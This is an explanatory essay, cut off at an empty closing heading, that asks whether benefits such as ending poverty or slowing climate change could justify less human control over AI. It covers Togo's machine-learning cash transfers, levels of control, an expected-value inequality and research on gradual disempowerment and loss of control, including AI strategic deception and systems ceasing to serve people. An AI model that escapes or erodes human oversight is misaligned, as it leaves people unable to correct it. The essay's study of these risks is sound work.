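# Can benefits such as ending poverty or slowing climate change justify less human control over AI?

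## What exactly would be given up, and for what?

Human control over artificial intelligence (AI) is people's ability to decide what AI systems do and to correct, suspend or replace them. Many people who build or study AI expect it to bring large gains in income, health and climate action. Some of these gains might be larger or come sooner if people controlled the systems less. Whether the gains could justify the loss of control depends heavily on which kind of control people would give up and how much they would gain by doing so.

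One example is an AI system that runs a country's cash transfers. Togo has already used machine learning for part of this job. In April 2020 its government launched Novissi, which sent emergency payments to people's mobile phones during the Covid-19 pandemic. The government had no register of poor households, so to extend the scheme to rural areas it worked with researchers who used machine learning on satellite images and phone records to estimate the wealth of each district and each phone subscriber. In 2022 Aiken, Bellue and colleagues checked the method against survey data in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*. The budget could cover the poorest 29% of people in the eligible districts. The phone-based method missed 53% of that group, while the other methods available to the government at the time missed between 59% and 78%. J-PAL, a network of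 poverty researchers, reports in *Using machine learning and mobile phone data* that the approach helped to enrol more than 138,500 people and that the transfers improved recipients' food security and mental health.

A far more capable successor might find the recipients, set the amounts and move the money for a whole country. People could have very different degrees of control over such a system.

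### Three levels of control

Under the most cautious arrangement, people make the decisions with advice from AI. In an anti-poverty program, for example, officials would get a ranked list of households from the system, with a suggested payment for each, and no money would be paid until a person approved it.

Bounded delegation goes further. The system decides within set limits, while people keep a working power to suspend or overrule it. Parliament might set the budget and the ministry a minimum payment, and the system would choose the recipients without anyone's approval. Togo's rural scheme was a mild example. The government set the objectives of reaching the poorest regions and then the poorest phone subscribers within them, and the algorithm's scores determined who qualified. Legal authority is not enough to make the power to overrule work. The ministry also needs staff who can tell when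 payments are going wrong and another way to pay people while the system is off.

Ceding control means letting AI systems make decisions that people can no longer reverse in practice. Suppose an AI system runs a country's welfare benefits and parliament keeps the legal right to switch it off. Parliament will not use that right if nobody understands the eligibility rules any longer, the old benefit offices have closed and a shutdown would leave millions of households without money for food for months. This can happen without any AI system rebelling. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, describe a "passive" loss of control, a category they take from the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large group of experts. Organisations hand important decisions to AI systems because of competitive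 pressure or because they trust the results, and the decisions then become too complex or opaque for people to oversee in practice.

Bounded delegation differs from ceded control in that people can reverse it. The number of decisions the system makes matters little. A system could choose every recipient under bounded delegation, while another that only maintains one payment formula could be impossible to recall. Published definitions of "loss of control" differ on whether the loss must be irreversible. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compared a range of definitions in *The Loss of Control Playbook* and found that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily treat the loss as irreversible, whereas the International AI Safety Report describes cases with no clear path to regaining control. Irreversible loss is harder to justify, since a government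 that regrets bounded delegation can end it.

The realistic alternative to ceding control is a system that already has some latitude in how it interprets orders. Uuk and colleagues draw on the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who distinguishes a system that follows orders to the letter from one that interprets them with common sense, one that models what people intend, and one that acts on what it believes they would approve of without waiting to be told. Yampolskiy regards the literal system as unsafe. In the transfer case, for example, a literal system ordered to reduce the number of poor households on the register could delete their entries. He regards the fully delegated system as a loss of control, so his term "delegated control" is close to ceding control and should not be confused with bounded delegation. Between these extremes, a system's behaviour becomes somewhat harder to predict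 as it gains freedom to interpret orders.

### What people could lose

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control more broadly, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Chin and colleagues say one should always ask who is in control and at what level. A ministry that stops choosing who receives transfers has lost control at a low level but may keep it at a higher one, where it decides what the transfers are for. The same system can also affect people differently. The paper cites cases in the Netherlands in which AI wrongly flagged benefits applicants for fraud. Such an applicant can lose control of their household finances while the ministry still runs the programme.

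The definition from Chin and colleagues gives some support to ceding control. If people care about a reliable supply of food, and the system supplies it more reliably than officials did, then perhaps they have become more "in control" of what matters to them. But the first half of the definition includes the ability to set new goals when the old ones no longer serve. People who get what they wanted in 2030 from a system they cannot redirect in 2040 meet only the second half.

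Three things that people could lose need separate names, because an arrangement can damage one and leave the others alone.

**Autonomy** is a person's capacity to direct their own life by their own reasons. Prunkl (2023), in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, divides it into authenticity and agency. Authenticity requires that a person's beliefs and values are not the product of manipulation or other distorting influences. Agency requires that the person can act on them, which depends on having meaningful options. An AI system that distributes cash gives people more options, but it could reduce their authenticity if it timed payments to exploit a family's weak moments and steer what they buy. It could also reduce their agency if it withheld money "for their own good". Prunkl asks that such trade-offs between freedoms be made explicit and that citizens be told about them.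 The trade-offs are hard to measure. Researchers have no agreed definition of autonomy for dealings between people and AI, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

**Collective self-government** is a people's shared power over the rules and institutions they live under. Togo's Novissi program first paid informal workers in and around the capital, many of whom the lockdown had forced to stop working. The government later turned to the rural poor. Data could inform that change, but somebody had to judge whose need came first and accept that the roughly 15% of households without a mobile phone would get nothing. If control over such choices were ceded to AI, citizens could still argue about them but could no longer settle them. The country would lose part of its self-government even if every household kept full authority over its own spending.

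**Humanity's influence over its future** is the largest of the three, and AI control of one country's transfer system would hardly affect it. It is at stake when AI systems take over many such functions in many countries, whether suddenly or slowly, which researchers call gradual disempowerment. Disempowerment here means a large and lasting fall in that influence.

### Power over and power to

A person can grow richer, healthier and freer in daily life and still have less say. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales explains how this is possible by separating two meanings of "power". One party has *power over* another to the extent that it can get the other to do things they would not otherwise do. A person has *power to* insofar as they can take a broad range of actions, and Bales is most interested in the ability to build a flourishing life.

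If one party gains illegitimate power over another, the other is necessarily worse off. But a party can gain power to do things without making anyone worse off. In Bales's example, a researcher who cures cancer gains wealth, and with it power to do many things, and the patients who recover gain such power too. So "AI systems will become powerful" does not by itself imply "people will become powerless", because the premise concerns power to do things and the conclusion follows automatically only from power over people.

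People can therefore gain "power to" while losing "power over". Suppose the ceded transfer system doubles the average payment. Families can now buy seed or keep a child in school, so their "power to" has grown. But the ministry and the voters behind it have lost their power over the system, and the system has gained power over the families, because they will do a good deal to keep qualifying. Bales makes a similar point about wages. An AI system that grew rich could direct human labour by employing people, and the jobs might help those people build decent lives.

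From these notions Bales derives three forms of disempowerment. Domination is subjection to illegitimate power. Incapacitation is the loss of the power to build a good day-to-day life. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. He describes a future with disenfranchisement but little incapacitation. In it, humanity keeps most of the Earth's resources and flourishes there, while AI systems control the rest of the galaxy and determine the broad course of civilisation. This future would score well on measures of income and health. Bales leaves open how bad it would be, and concedes that some would not call it disempowerment.

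Bales also distinguishes having power over people from disempowering them. A basketball coach has power over a team that has consented to be trained, but nobody would say that the coach disempowers the players. Whether an AI system with power over people dominates them depends on whether its power is legitimate, and Bales mostly stays neutral on that question. In a note, however, he considers a mixed case, in which someone benefits from another's power although the holder does not exercise it for their sake. He counts this as domination and says that its harm must be weighed against the benefits. On this view, ceding control in such a case does some harm even if people end up better off, but the size of that harm is still to be determined.

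### Two reasons to value control

People may value control over AI for its results or for its own sake, and anyone who confuses these two reasons will misjudge how control compares with AI's benefits.

Something has *instrumental value* if it is valuable because of its effects. *Algorithmic targeting and artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in adaptive social cash systems*, a case study of a programme in Pakistan, traces the exclusion of some people to shortcomings in the programme's design, data and algorithmic decisions. If officials can find such a fault and overrule the system, the excluded families get their money. In this example, control is as valuable as the payments it restores, and it would have no instrumental value of this kind if the system never made mistakes.

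*Intrinsic value* is the value something has apart from its effects. If the transfer system made no errors and always adopted the rules that citizens would have chosen after a full debate, they would get the same payments under the same rules but would no longer choose those rules. Anyone who thinks citizens would still lose something of value believes that control has intrinsic value, while anyone who disagrees believes its value is only instrumental.

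The claim that human control over AI has value in itself is easy to confuse with a claim about the effects of losing it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies methods from safety engineering to AI, reports the view that loss of control is a harm in itself, alongside financial loss and loss of life. But it then describes this harm as psychological. Distress is an effect of losing control, and a system that kept people calm and contented could prevent it. If control has intrinsic value, losing it would be a harm even if nobody felt distressed.

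The intrinsic value of control may also depend on who holds it. Bales remarks that a cruel dictator's loss of control over a society, which few people would mourn, differs from a loss of democratic control.

### The comparison as an inequality

Stix and colleagues advise anyone who gives an AI system wider permissions to weigh the benefits and risks of those permissions against the benefits and risks of reduced oversight. The same weighing, for a whole society and for control that people cannot take back, comes to this. Cede control only if

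(1 − *p*)*B* − *pL* − *a* > *b*

Here *B* is the benefit if people cede control and things go well, and *b* is the benefit they would get from AI if they kept control. The chance that ceding control goes wrong is *p*, and *L* is the loss if it does. The last term, *a*, is the intrinsic value of control.

The left side is what people can expect from ceding control. With probability 1 − *p* they receive *B*, and with probability *p* they suffer *L*. They lose *a* either way, because they have given up control even if the system behaves well. The right side is what they can expect from keeping control, allowing for anything that goes wrong there too. The instrumental value of control has no separate term because *p* and *L* already reflect it. The power to correct the system would have made failure rarer or less severe, so including that value in *a* would count it twice.

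Moving *a* to one side gives the break-even value, the intrinsic value of control at which keeping it and ceding it come out equal:

break-even value = (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL* − *b*

If control is worth more than this in itself, people should keep it. The numbers below are illustrations, not estimates. *B* is 100 and *L* is 300, so failure would do three times as much harm as success would do good.

| Case | *b* | *p* | Break-even value |
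|---|---|---|---|
| AI under human control brings most of the benefit | 70 | 0.05 | 10 |
| The same, with *b* wrongly set to zero | 0 | 0.05 | 80 |
| Failure twice as likely | 70 | 0.10 | −10 |

In the top row, the expected benefit is 0.95 × 100 = 95 and the expected loss is 0.05 × 300 = 15, which leaves 80. Subtracting the 70 people could have had anyway leaves 10. So ceding control makes sense only for someone who values control for its own sake at less than a tenth of the full benefit.

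The comparison should count only the *additional benefit*, meaning the gain that comes only from reducing control. Here that is 30, the difference between 100 and 70, before any allowance for risk. The middle row instead compares a world transformed by AI with one that gets no benefits from AI, so it counts everything AI could do as a gain from giving up control. This mistake is easy to make in conversation. It raises the break-even value from 10 to 80, so even someone who valued control highly would seem bound to give it up.

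The Togo evaluation illustrates why *b* must be chosen carefully, since a method's measured benefit depends on the alternative. The phone-based approach reduced wrongful exclusions by 4–21% compared with the geographic methods that the government was considering, but increased them by 9–35% compared with methods that need a comprehensive social registry, which Togo did not have. For *b*, the right alternative is the best that people could realistically achieve with AI while keeping control, and this may already be considerable. J-PAL reports that digital targeting cut the time to deliver aid from nine months to three and a half and lowered operating costs by 40% in a 2025 pilot in Mzuzu, Malawi. The charity GiveDirectly ran that programme, so gains like these count towards *b* and do not support ceding control.

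With a 10% chance of failure, the expected benefit falls to 90 and the expected loss rises to 30. The net value is 60, less than the 70 available if humans keep control, so ceding control is the worse choice even for someone who assigns it no intrinsic value. With these values of *B*, *b* and *L*, that becomes true once *p* exceeds 30/400, or 7.5%, and each percentage point of risk lowers the break-even value of *a* by 4. A modestly higher estimate of *p* can therefore be enough to rule out ceding control, whatever the answer to the philosophical question about *a*.

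Nobody has measured *p*. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 empirical studies of properties that could lead to loss of control, such as strategic deception, in systems available up to mid-2025. They rated the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, and they stress that this is a grade of the evidence, not an estimate of probability. Their review also leaves out passive loss of control, in which people hand over decisions until oversight becomes impractical. This is how a transfer system would most likely lead to loss of control.

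The inequality also makes the large assumption that payments received, lives saved and the worth of governing oneself can all be measured on one scale, so that a number for *a* can be subtracted from a number for *B*. Bales faces a similar difficulty when he considers whether power is zero-sum. He observes that gains and losses of power would have to be reduced to a common measure before anyone could show that they cancel out, and he frames his argument to avoid doing this. The inequality does need a common measure, and if there is none, the break-even value of 10 is meaningless, though it is still a mistake to set *b* to zero.

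## Do poverty reduction and climate action require giving up control?

Poverty reduction and climate action mostly do not require giving up control. Most of the gains that researchers have measured or projected could come from AI systems that people can still correct or switch off, so these gains count towards *b*, the benefit available if people keep control. But human reviewers sometimes make a good system's decisions worse, and voters sometimes refuse policies that would help the poor or the climate. In those cases, reducing control could add a large benefit.

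### A hopeful forecast for poor countries

Dario Amodei, CEO of the AI company Anthropic, published one of the most optimistic forecasts in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can run as millions of copies, and guesses what might happen in the five to ten years after it arrives. In his "dream scenario", developing economies grow by 20% a year. GDP per person in sub-Saharan Africa, which he puts at about $2,000, would then reach China's current level in five to ten years.

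Half of that growth would come from the spread of new technology, including medicines, energy and better logistics. The other half would come from better economic decisions, and Amodei speculates about "AI finance ministers and central bankers" making them. Only this second half has much to do with control. Without population growth, $2,000 per person becomes about $5,200 after ten years at 10% annual growth and about $12,400 at 20%. So even if growth reached 20%, handing economic policy to AI could add at most about $7,200 per person. The gain would probably be much smaller, because a government can take good advice and keep the power to reject it. Amodei's precedent is the East Asian economies that grew by about 10% a year in the late 20th century, where human planners made the decisions. He doesn't think governments will, or should, turn their economic policy over to an AI.

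Amodei is also less confident about economic growth than about inventions. He argues that intelligence helps a great deal with designing a vaccine, but an economy depends on laws, habits and governments that intelligence cannot easily change. Corruption and poverty make each other worse. Some people will refuse treatments that work, and he opposes forcing them. He is more hopeful about health, and guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach the poorest countries within five to ten years. These are guesses, and his company sells AI. He calls the 20% figure a goal, not what happens by default.

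By default, AI could even widen the gap between countries. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026), the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, expects growth from AI to be concentrated in high-income countries and knowledge-based services. According to Altiorem's *Energy and AI*, a summary of an earlier IEA report, only around 60% of people in emerging and developing economies have reliable internet access.

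Measured results are much more modest than the forecast, and they come from systems under human control, like the cash transfers in Togo and Malawi. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran with doctors in a lower-middle-income country. Doctors who had AI help after a course in using it scored 71.4% on diagnosis, compared with 42.6% for the others. That is a large gain from AI that only advises, but a higher diagnostic score is only limited evidence of how many patients recovered.

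### How much carbon could AI save?

Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025), in *Green and intelligent*, estimated how far AI could cut emissions from three sectors that together produce nearly half of the world's greenhouse gases. They assumed that people adopt a clean technology slowly at first, then quickly, until the market is saturated. How widely people adopt it depends on its price, its appeal and how easy it is to obtain. Stern and colleagues judged how much AI could improve each of these by 2035 and calculated the resulting increase in adoption. For power and cars, they also estimated how much more efficiently people could use the equipment with AI.

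| Sector | What AI would do | Saving in 2035, billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Forecast supply and demand, and get up to 20% more out of solar and wind capacity | 1.8 |
| Meat and dairy | Find alternative proteins with better taste and texture and, in the highest estimate, lower cost | 0.9–3.0 |
| Cars and other light vehicles | Help people share vehicles, find cheaper batteries and choose sites for chargers | 0.5–0.6 |

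The total is 3.2–5.4 billion tonnes a year, well above the 0.4–1.6 billion tonnes that Stern and colleagues expect data centres to add. Very little of it depends on giving up control. More than half of the highest estimate comes from people eating alternative proteins, whose market share would reach 27–50% with AI's help, compared with 8–14% without it. An AI system that nobody can switch off would be no better at finding a protein that people like. It could push consumers harder, and Stern and colleagues count "nudging" among AI's uses, but steering people's tastes without their knowledge would reduce their autonomy.

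The estimate assumes that people adopt AI applications widely, and it leaves out rebound effects, the extra consumption that follows when efficiency makes something cheaper. In *AI and climate change* (2025), the IEA gives a lower figure, 1.4 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2035, from the wide adoption of existing applications in sectors such as industry, transport and buildings. IEA analysts writing for the energy website RiEnergia put the saving at around 5% of emissions, far less than climate goals require. Even that saving may not happen, because the IEA sees "no momentum" that would ensure such wide adoption. The obstacles it lists include regulation, social resistance, and a lack of data, infrastructure and skills. Self-driving cars could also add to emissions if they drew people away from public transport.

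AI could cancel out much of the energy it saves by speeding up economic growth. In its 2026 report, the IEA estimates that well-documented applications could save over 13 exajoules by 2035, or 3% of the world's final energy consumption. It also estimates that faster growth due to AI could raise global energy demand by 1–4% in the same year. The two percentages are shares of slightly different totals, but comparing them suggests that the net saving could be close to zero.

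### When AI's growth warms the planet

Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, follow this growth effect to the end of the century. They start from DICE, a standard model of the world economy and the climate in which production causes emissions, emissions warm the planet and warming destroys part of what the economy produces. Their version, DICE-AI, adds a sector that produces AI. In simplified notation, emissions before any costly clean-up are

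*E* = (1 − *m*)(*sK* + *tH*)

Here *K* is ordinary capital such as factories, and *H* is AI capital such as data centres. Each unit of ordinary capital emits *s*, and each unit of AI capital emits a larger amount, *t*. AI's applications avoid a share *m* of emissions. Estimates like those of Stern and colleagues concern *m*. Ye and colleagues choose a value of *m* at which AI saves 3 billion tonnes of emissions in 2035, between the figures from Stern and colleagues and the IEA. But AI also makes the economy richer and attracts investment, so *K* and *H* rise. In both futures that Ye and colleagues model, the added emissions from this growth exceed the savings.

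In the first future, AI resembles earlier information and communication technology (ICT) and raises growth modestly. In the second, it resembles a new industrial revolution. "Business as usual" in the table means weak climate policy, with a carbon price that starts at $6 a tonne in 2020 and rises by 2.5% a year.

| | ICT-like AI | AI like an industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in income per person in 2100 (1.8% without AI) | 2.1% | 4.1% |
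| Extra warming by 2100, business as usual | 0.1°C | 0.8°C |
| Share of AI's economic gains offset by climate costs: | | |
| business as usual | about a fifth | about a quarter |
| warming limited to 2°C | 10.6% | 3.0% |
| best carbon tax | 3.6% | 1.1% |

Ye and colleagues calculate the last three rows by first simulating an ideal world in which AI brings its economic benefits without adding to warming. The difference between that world and one without AI is the largest gain AI could bring. They then add the extra warming back and measure how much of this gain disappears. For AI to reduce emissions on balance under business as usual, its applications would have to cut the carbon intensity of the economy by around 28% in the ICT-like case and 90% in the other. They consider this very difficult, and probably unrealistic in the second case.

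Climate policy makes a bigger difference than AI's ability to help people adapt. Under business as usual and without AI-powered adaptation, such as better flood warnings, the warming caused by AI's industrial revolution does as much harm as a permanent 25.7% cut in consumption. Adaptation lowers this to 23.2%, while the best carbon tax alone lowers it to 2.5%. Governments can introduce such a tax while keeping full control of AI, so its benefit belongs to *b* as long as they are willing to act.

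The model has no variable for who controls AI, and its results depend heavily on assumed growth rates. Dividing the climate costs by the share of the gains they offset implies that AI's full benefit is worth about 8% of consumption in the ICT-like future and nearly 90% in the other. If ceding control turned the first future into the second, the additional benefit would be huge. But Ye and colleagues based the second on past industrial revolutions, during which people stayed in charge. The model also leaves out income distribution, so a large gain for the world could still fail to reach poor countries.

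### Knowledge and money

Less human control over AI would help only if that control is holding back progress. A lack of knowledge holds back much of the work on poverty and climate. Nobody has yet found a cheap enough battery or a single-dose vaccine that ends malaria. Amodei thinks the rate of major discoveries in biology could rise tenfold or more with enough talented researchers, which powerful AI would supply. Those researchers would still have to wait for cells to grow and patients to respond. A laboratory can let AI plan its experiments while keeping the power to stop them, and a battery design works equally well no matter who can switch off the AI that found it.

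Rules slow research down too. Amodei believes that bureaucracy around clinical trials adds unnecessary delay. If he is right, human oversight makes patients wait longer than they need to, but people can shorten the approval process themselves. If regulators used AI to read trial data faster and still made the final decision, patients would get the drug sooner without anyone giving up control.

Efforts to reduce poverty and slow climate change often lack money more than knowledge. Stern and colleagues point out that Africa has about 60% of the world's best solar resources but received less than 2% of clean energy investment in 2023. Investors stay away partly because they know too little about the risks of individual projects. AI could help by estimating those risks from data on earlier projects, which requires no authority over anybody. To move large sums to poor countries without rich countries'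 consent, an AI system would need power over rich countries' budgets, and it would then be removing a political obstacle.

### When human review makes decisions worse

A more serious problem for people who want to keep control is that it can make decisions slower and worse. If an official has to approve every payment, families wait longer, and the official may overrule the system when it is right.

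Earlier research gives reason to worry that adding a person can make an AI's results worse. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments. People working with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them improved on the person's performance by 0.46 when the person was better than the AI, but made the result 0.54 worse than the AI's own when the AI was better. AI has improved a great deal since those experiments, so it may now be better than people at more tasks.

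Newer trials often show the same pattern. Bentegeac and colleagues gave difficult written cases to 97 doctors, most of them in France and three-quarters of them kidney specialists. Doctors without AI included the right diagnosis among their top three in 37.2% of cases, compared with 57.5% for doctors who saw suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-5 and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone. In 178 responses, the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, but the doctor switched to the right answer in only 85. By contrast, only one of 69 answers that were right at first became wrong after the doctor saw an incorrect suggestion. On these cases, a hospital that let GPT-5 decide would have got about 20 more diagnoses right out of every 100 than one that used it to advise doctors.

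That gap might shrink in a real hospital. Each written case had a single diagnosis and neatly arranged information, whereas patients' records are often incomplete and full of irrelevant detail. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a 2026 review by Chen and colleagues in which language models beat humans in only a third of head-to-head comparisons, and less often when the tasks were more realistic or the clinicians more experienced.

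*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used more realistic cases, taken from messages in which general physicians asked specialists for advice. In the study, 101 American physicians wrote treatment plans without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, or with any tool they liked. AI help improved the plans, but assisted physicians still scored below many AI systems working alone, often because they left out useful suggestions.

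The same study shows why a hospital might want to keep the physicians. Depending on the system, unchecked AI advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, mostly by omitting something important. Doing nothing would have been worse, with potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. But the physicians' own plans included things the AI had missed, and adding the AI's good suggestions to those plans would have produced better results than either the physicians actually achieved or the AI achieved alone.

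Few trials directly test what happens when the human is removed. *The Role of Computational Models in the Detection of Colorectal Carcinoma* describes one that Djinbachian and colleagues published in 2024, in which AI judging bowel polyps alone did no worse than doctors judging them with AI's help. But overall accuracy was limited, so this result did not show that the AI was safe enough.

In other work, human involvement clearly helps, and people who do a task badly can still be useful judges of how others do it. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports on people who answered quiz questions in teams with AI systems. The people got only slightly more than a third of the answers right alone. The teams got 81.7% right, compared with roughly 75% from picking the best AI on the team for each question. The final answer differed from both AI answers only 7.7% of the time, so people mostly helped by choosing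 which AI to believe.

AI can also make human review faster and more accurate. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tests a tool for checking cases in which a court may rule against someone who has not responded to a claim, such as a demand to repay a debt. Reviewers who used the tool were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than those who didn't and took 24% to 34% less time. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 health-care studies by Liu and colleagues, in which clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either handed the case to the other, so some of the delay and error in human review comes from organizing it poorly.

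All this evidence concerns the review of individual cases, which people can give up without ceding control. If an official spent ten minutes approving each of the 138,500 people who joined Togo's programme through digital targeting, the work would take about 23,000 hours, or some 13 years full-time. Checking a random 1% would take about 230 hours, or roughly six weeks for one person. If the sample contained too many errors, the ministry would suspend the system. This approach, called bounded delegation, avoids nearly all the delay. It works even where no one could approve each decision in time. An electricity grid operator, for instance, can set limits in advance, let AI balance supply and demand from second to second, and take it offline if it doesn't work as intended.

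So the evidence against human reviewers mostly raises *b*. In the earlier numerical example, ceding control was worth 80 and keeping it 70. If the 70 came from a system in which people approved every case, and bounded delegation raised it to 85, keeping control would be better even for someone who didn't value control for its own sake. Ceding control could then save only the cost of the staff and backup systems that make it possible in practice to suspend the AI, though that cost may be considerable for a poor government.

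### When voters are the obstacle

A lack of political will is the one obstacle that giving up control might remove and bounded delegation might not. Voters who can overrule an AI system can repeal its carbon tax, so the tax might last only if they could not overrule the system. Firms could then build clean power stations without worrying that the next government would repeal the tax. Similarly, a system that took no bribes and that no minister could interfere with might get money past corrupt officials. In these cases, part of the benefit comes from people being unable to reverse the decision.

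Figures from Ye and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much ceding control could add. In the scenario where AI resembles an industrial revolution, if AI's full economic gain is 100, about 75 remains after climate costs under business as usual, and about 99 remains under the best carbon tax. If voters would never accept the tax and an AI system would impose it, ceding control would add about 24.

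But people do not always need to give up control to get this benefit. Parliaments already protect some policies from short-term politics by handing them to independent bodies, such as central banks, while keeping the legal power to take them back. Amodei expects AI to make clean technology so much cheaper that many objections to climate action disappear. If he is right, voters might accept a policy that they reject today, and the gain would count toward *b* instead of the additional benefit.

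Suppose none of that happens, and give control no intrinsic value. If failure would again cost 300, ceding control pays only when

(1 − *p*) × 99 − 300*p* > 75

which requires the chance of failure, *p*, to be below about 6%. In the ICT-like future, where the tax saves less, the limit is about 4%. Both limits assume that the AI system would choose a good tax in the first place, and would go on choosing well after people had lost the power to correct it.

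## How much do the benefits depend on people keeping control?

If nobody can overrule an AI system, its carbon tax or cash transfers last only as long as the system keeps them in place. The chance that ceding control goes wrong, *p*, must therefore cover every later year as well as the first. Some researchers think this chance is high even if no AI system ever turns against people, since institutions treat people well partly because they need people's work and consent. Others reply that well-aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably does what people want, could serve people better than they serve themselves. The evidence is too limited to settle this, which is a reason to learn more before giving up control that people can't take back.

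### Why institutions serve people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe that markets and governments do not automatically serve people. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking or boycotting companies, and also without trying, because farms, offices and armies cannot run without people. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this second kind of influence matters more, and that people overlook it because nobody has seen a society without it.

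Firms pay people because they need workers, and they make what people want because people have wages to spend. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and around 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour for over a century. If AI does most work more cheaply, wages shrink and households lose influence over what firms produce. A firm that insists on close human oversight would lose business to one that doesn't. People could start losing influence well before AI replaces anyone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that workers will first compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If those teams are more efficient but their output reflects human values less well, important work will come to reflect those values less too.

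Governments need people to pay taxes, fight wars and staff offices. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need gave rulers a reason to educate the population and extend political rights. It also limited abuse, since soldiers and officials can refuse orders. A government that was funded by taxes on AI companies and had an automated police force would lose much less by ignoring its citizens.

The argument about culture is similar. Beliefs and customs used to spread only through people, so an ideology that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write, select and distribute most of what people read and watch, a harmful ideology could spread even without a healthy community to pass it on.

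These areas may not keep each other in check, even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks. If wages collapsed, the government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on a government that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, where repairing the economy gives the government more responsibility just as its own reasons to serve people are weakening. Companies could meanwhile spend their growing wealth on lobbying and shaping public opinion.

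The argument depends on AI becoming a cheaper substitute for people in nearly everything. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that gradual scenarios like this one assume uninterrupted technical progress. If people stayed essential to some large part of the economy or the state, they would keep some leverage.

### Nobody left to enforce the promise

Suppose a country gives an AI system control of its welfare payments in return for a promise that they will double. A government that broke such a promise today would risk strikes, unpaid taxes and defeat at the next election. If people had given up control and the economy no longer needed their work, they would have no comparable way to respond. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, made the general point in an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025: "Life can only get so bad when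 you're needed." The payments would continue only if the system's goals, or its owner's goodwill, happened to favour them.

Even a small yearly risk then adds up. If there is a 1% chance each year that the system permanently stops serving people, the chance that this happens within 50 years is about 40%. Under the assumptions in the carbon tax example, ceding control was worthwhile only if *p* stayed below about 6%. Staying below that limit over 50 years would require a yearly risk of no more than about one in 800. Governments under human control break promises too, and probably more often, but voters can restore a benefit that a government has cut.

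States that live on oil revenue are the closest existing parallel. Kulveit and colleagues note that such states depend less on their citizens and so act more independently of them. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose rulers have spent oil money on public jobs and services. The parallel is therefore better evidence that people would lose political influence than that they would lose their income. But oil states still need people to run their ministries and police forces, so their record is weak evidence about a state that needs hardly anyone.

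Duvenaud admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people could not keep collecting a small share of an enormous machine economy forever. He expects the early years to look good for the average person, with cheaper goods and better services. The danger he describes comes later, when the machine economy has grown so much that land or energy runs short and keeping people alive uses resources that AI systems could put to other work. If he is right, a decade of generous payments would be weak evidence that the payments will last.

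### How large is the loss, and how likely?

Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes that imply very different values of *L*, the loss if ceding control goes wrong. In *relative* disempowerment, which resembles the disenfranchisement that Bales describes, people stay rich but lose nearly all their economic and political influence. *L* might then be small if measured in income and health, but Kulveit and colleagues still count this outcome as an enormous loss because humanity could no longer direct resources to its own ends. Including that loss in both *L* and *a*, the intrinsic value of control, would count it twice.

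Under *absolute* disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is wealthy. AI systems might outbid them for land and energy, or markets might stop maintaining the food supply chains people rely on. AI would then increase poverty instead of ending it, and Kulveit and colleagues think human extinction is a plausible outcome.

The only estimates of *p*, the chance of disaster if people cede control, are personal ones. Duvenaud puts the chance of "doom", the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70–80% by 2100. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control of the Earth to AI in a way that led to extinction. Critch's figure is the chance that both events happen, so the chance of disaster if people do cede control must be at least as high. On his view, then, *p* is at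 least 50%, and no benefit discussed so far comes close to justifying the risk. But these researchers study the danger because they believe in it, and their estimates are not based on data.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a blog post replying to the paper, rates one part of the risk much lower. Its author guesses that if people solve the alignment problem, the disempowerment of *all* humans is ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power in a few human hands or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The author argues that people would still own companies and land, so they would receive income from them even after wages disappeared, and that governments could tax whatever AI systems earned.

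Most people in extreme poverty own hardly any shares or other capital, so an economy in which all income goes to owners would help them only if the owners or their governments chose to share it. A future in which a few hundred people control everything may not count as the disempowerment of humanity. But if those few stopped paying for cash transfers to the poor, giving up control in return for less poverty would have failed.

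### The case for handing over

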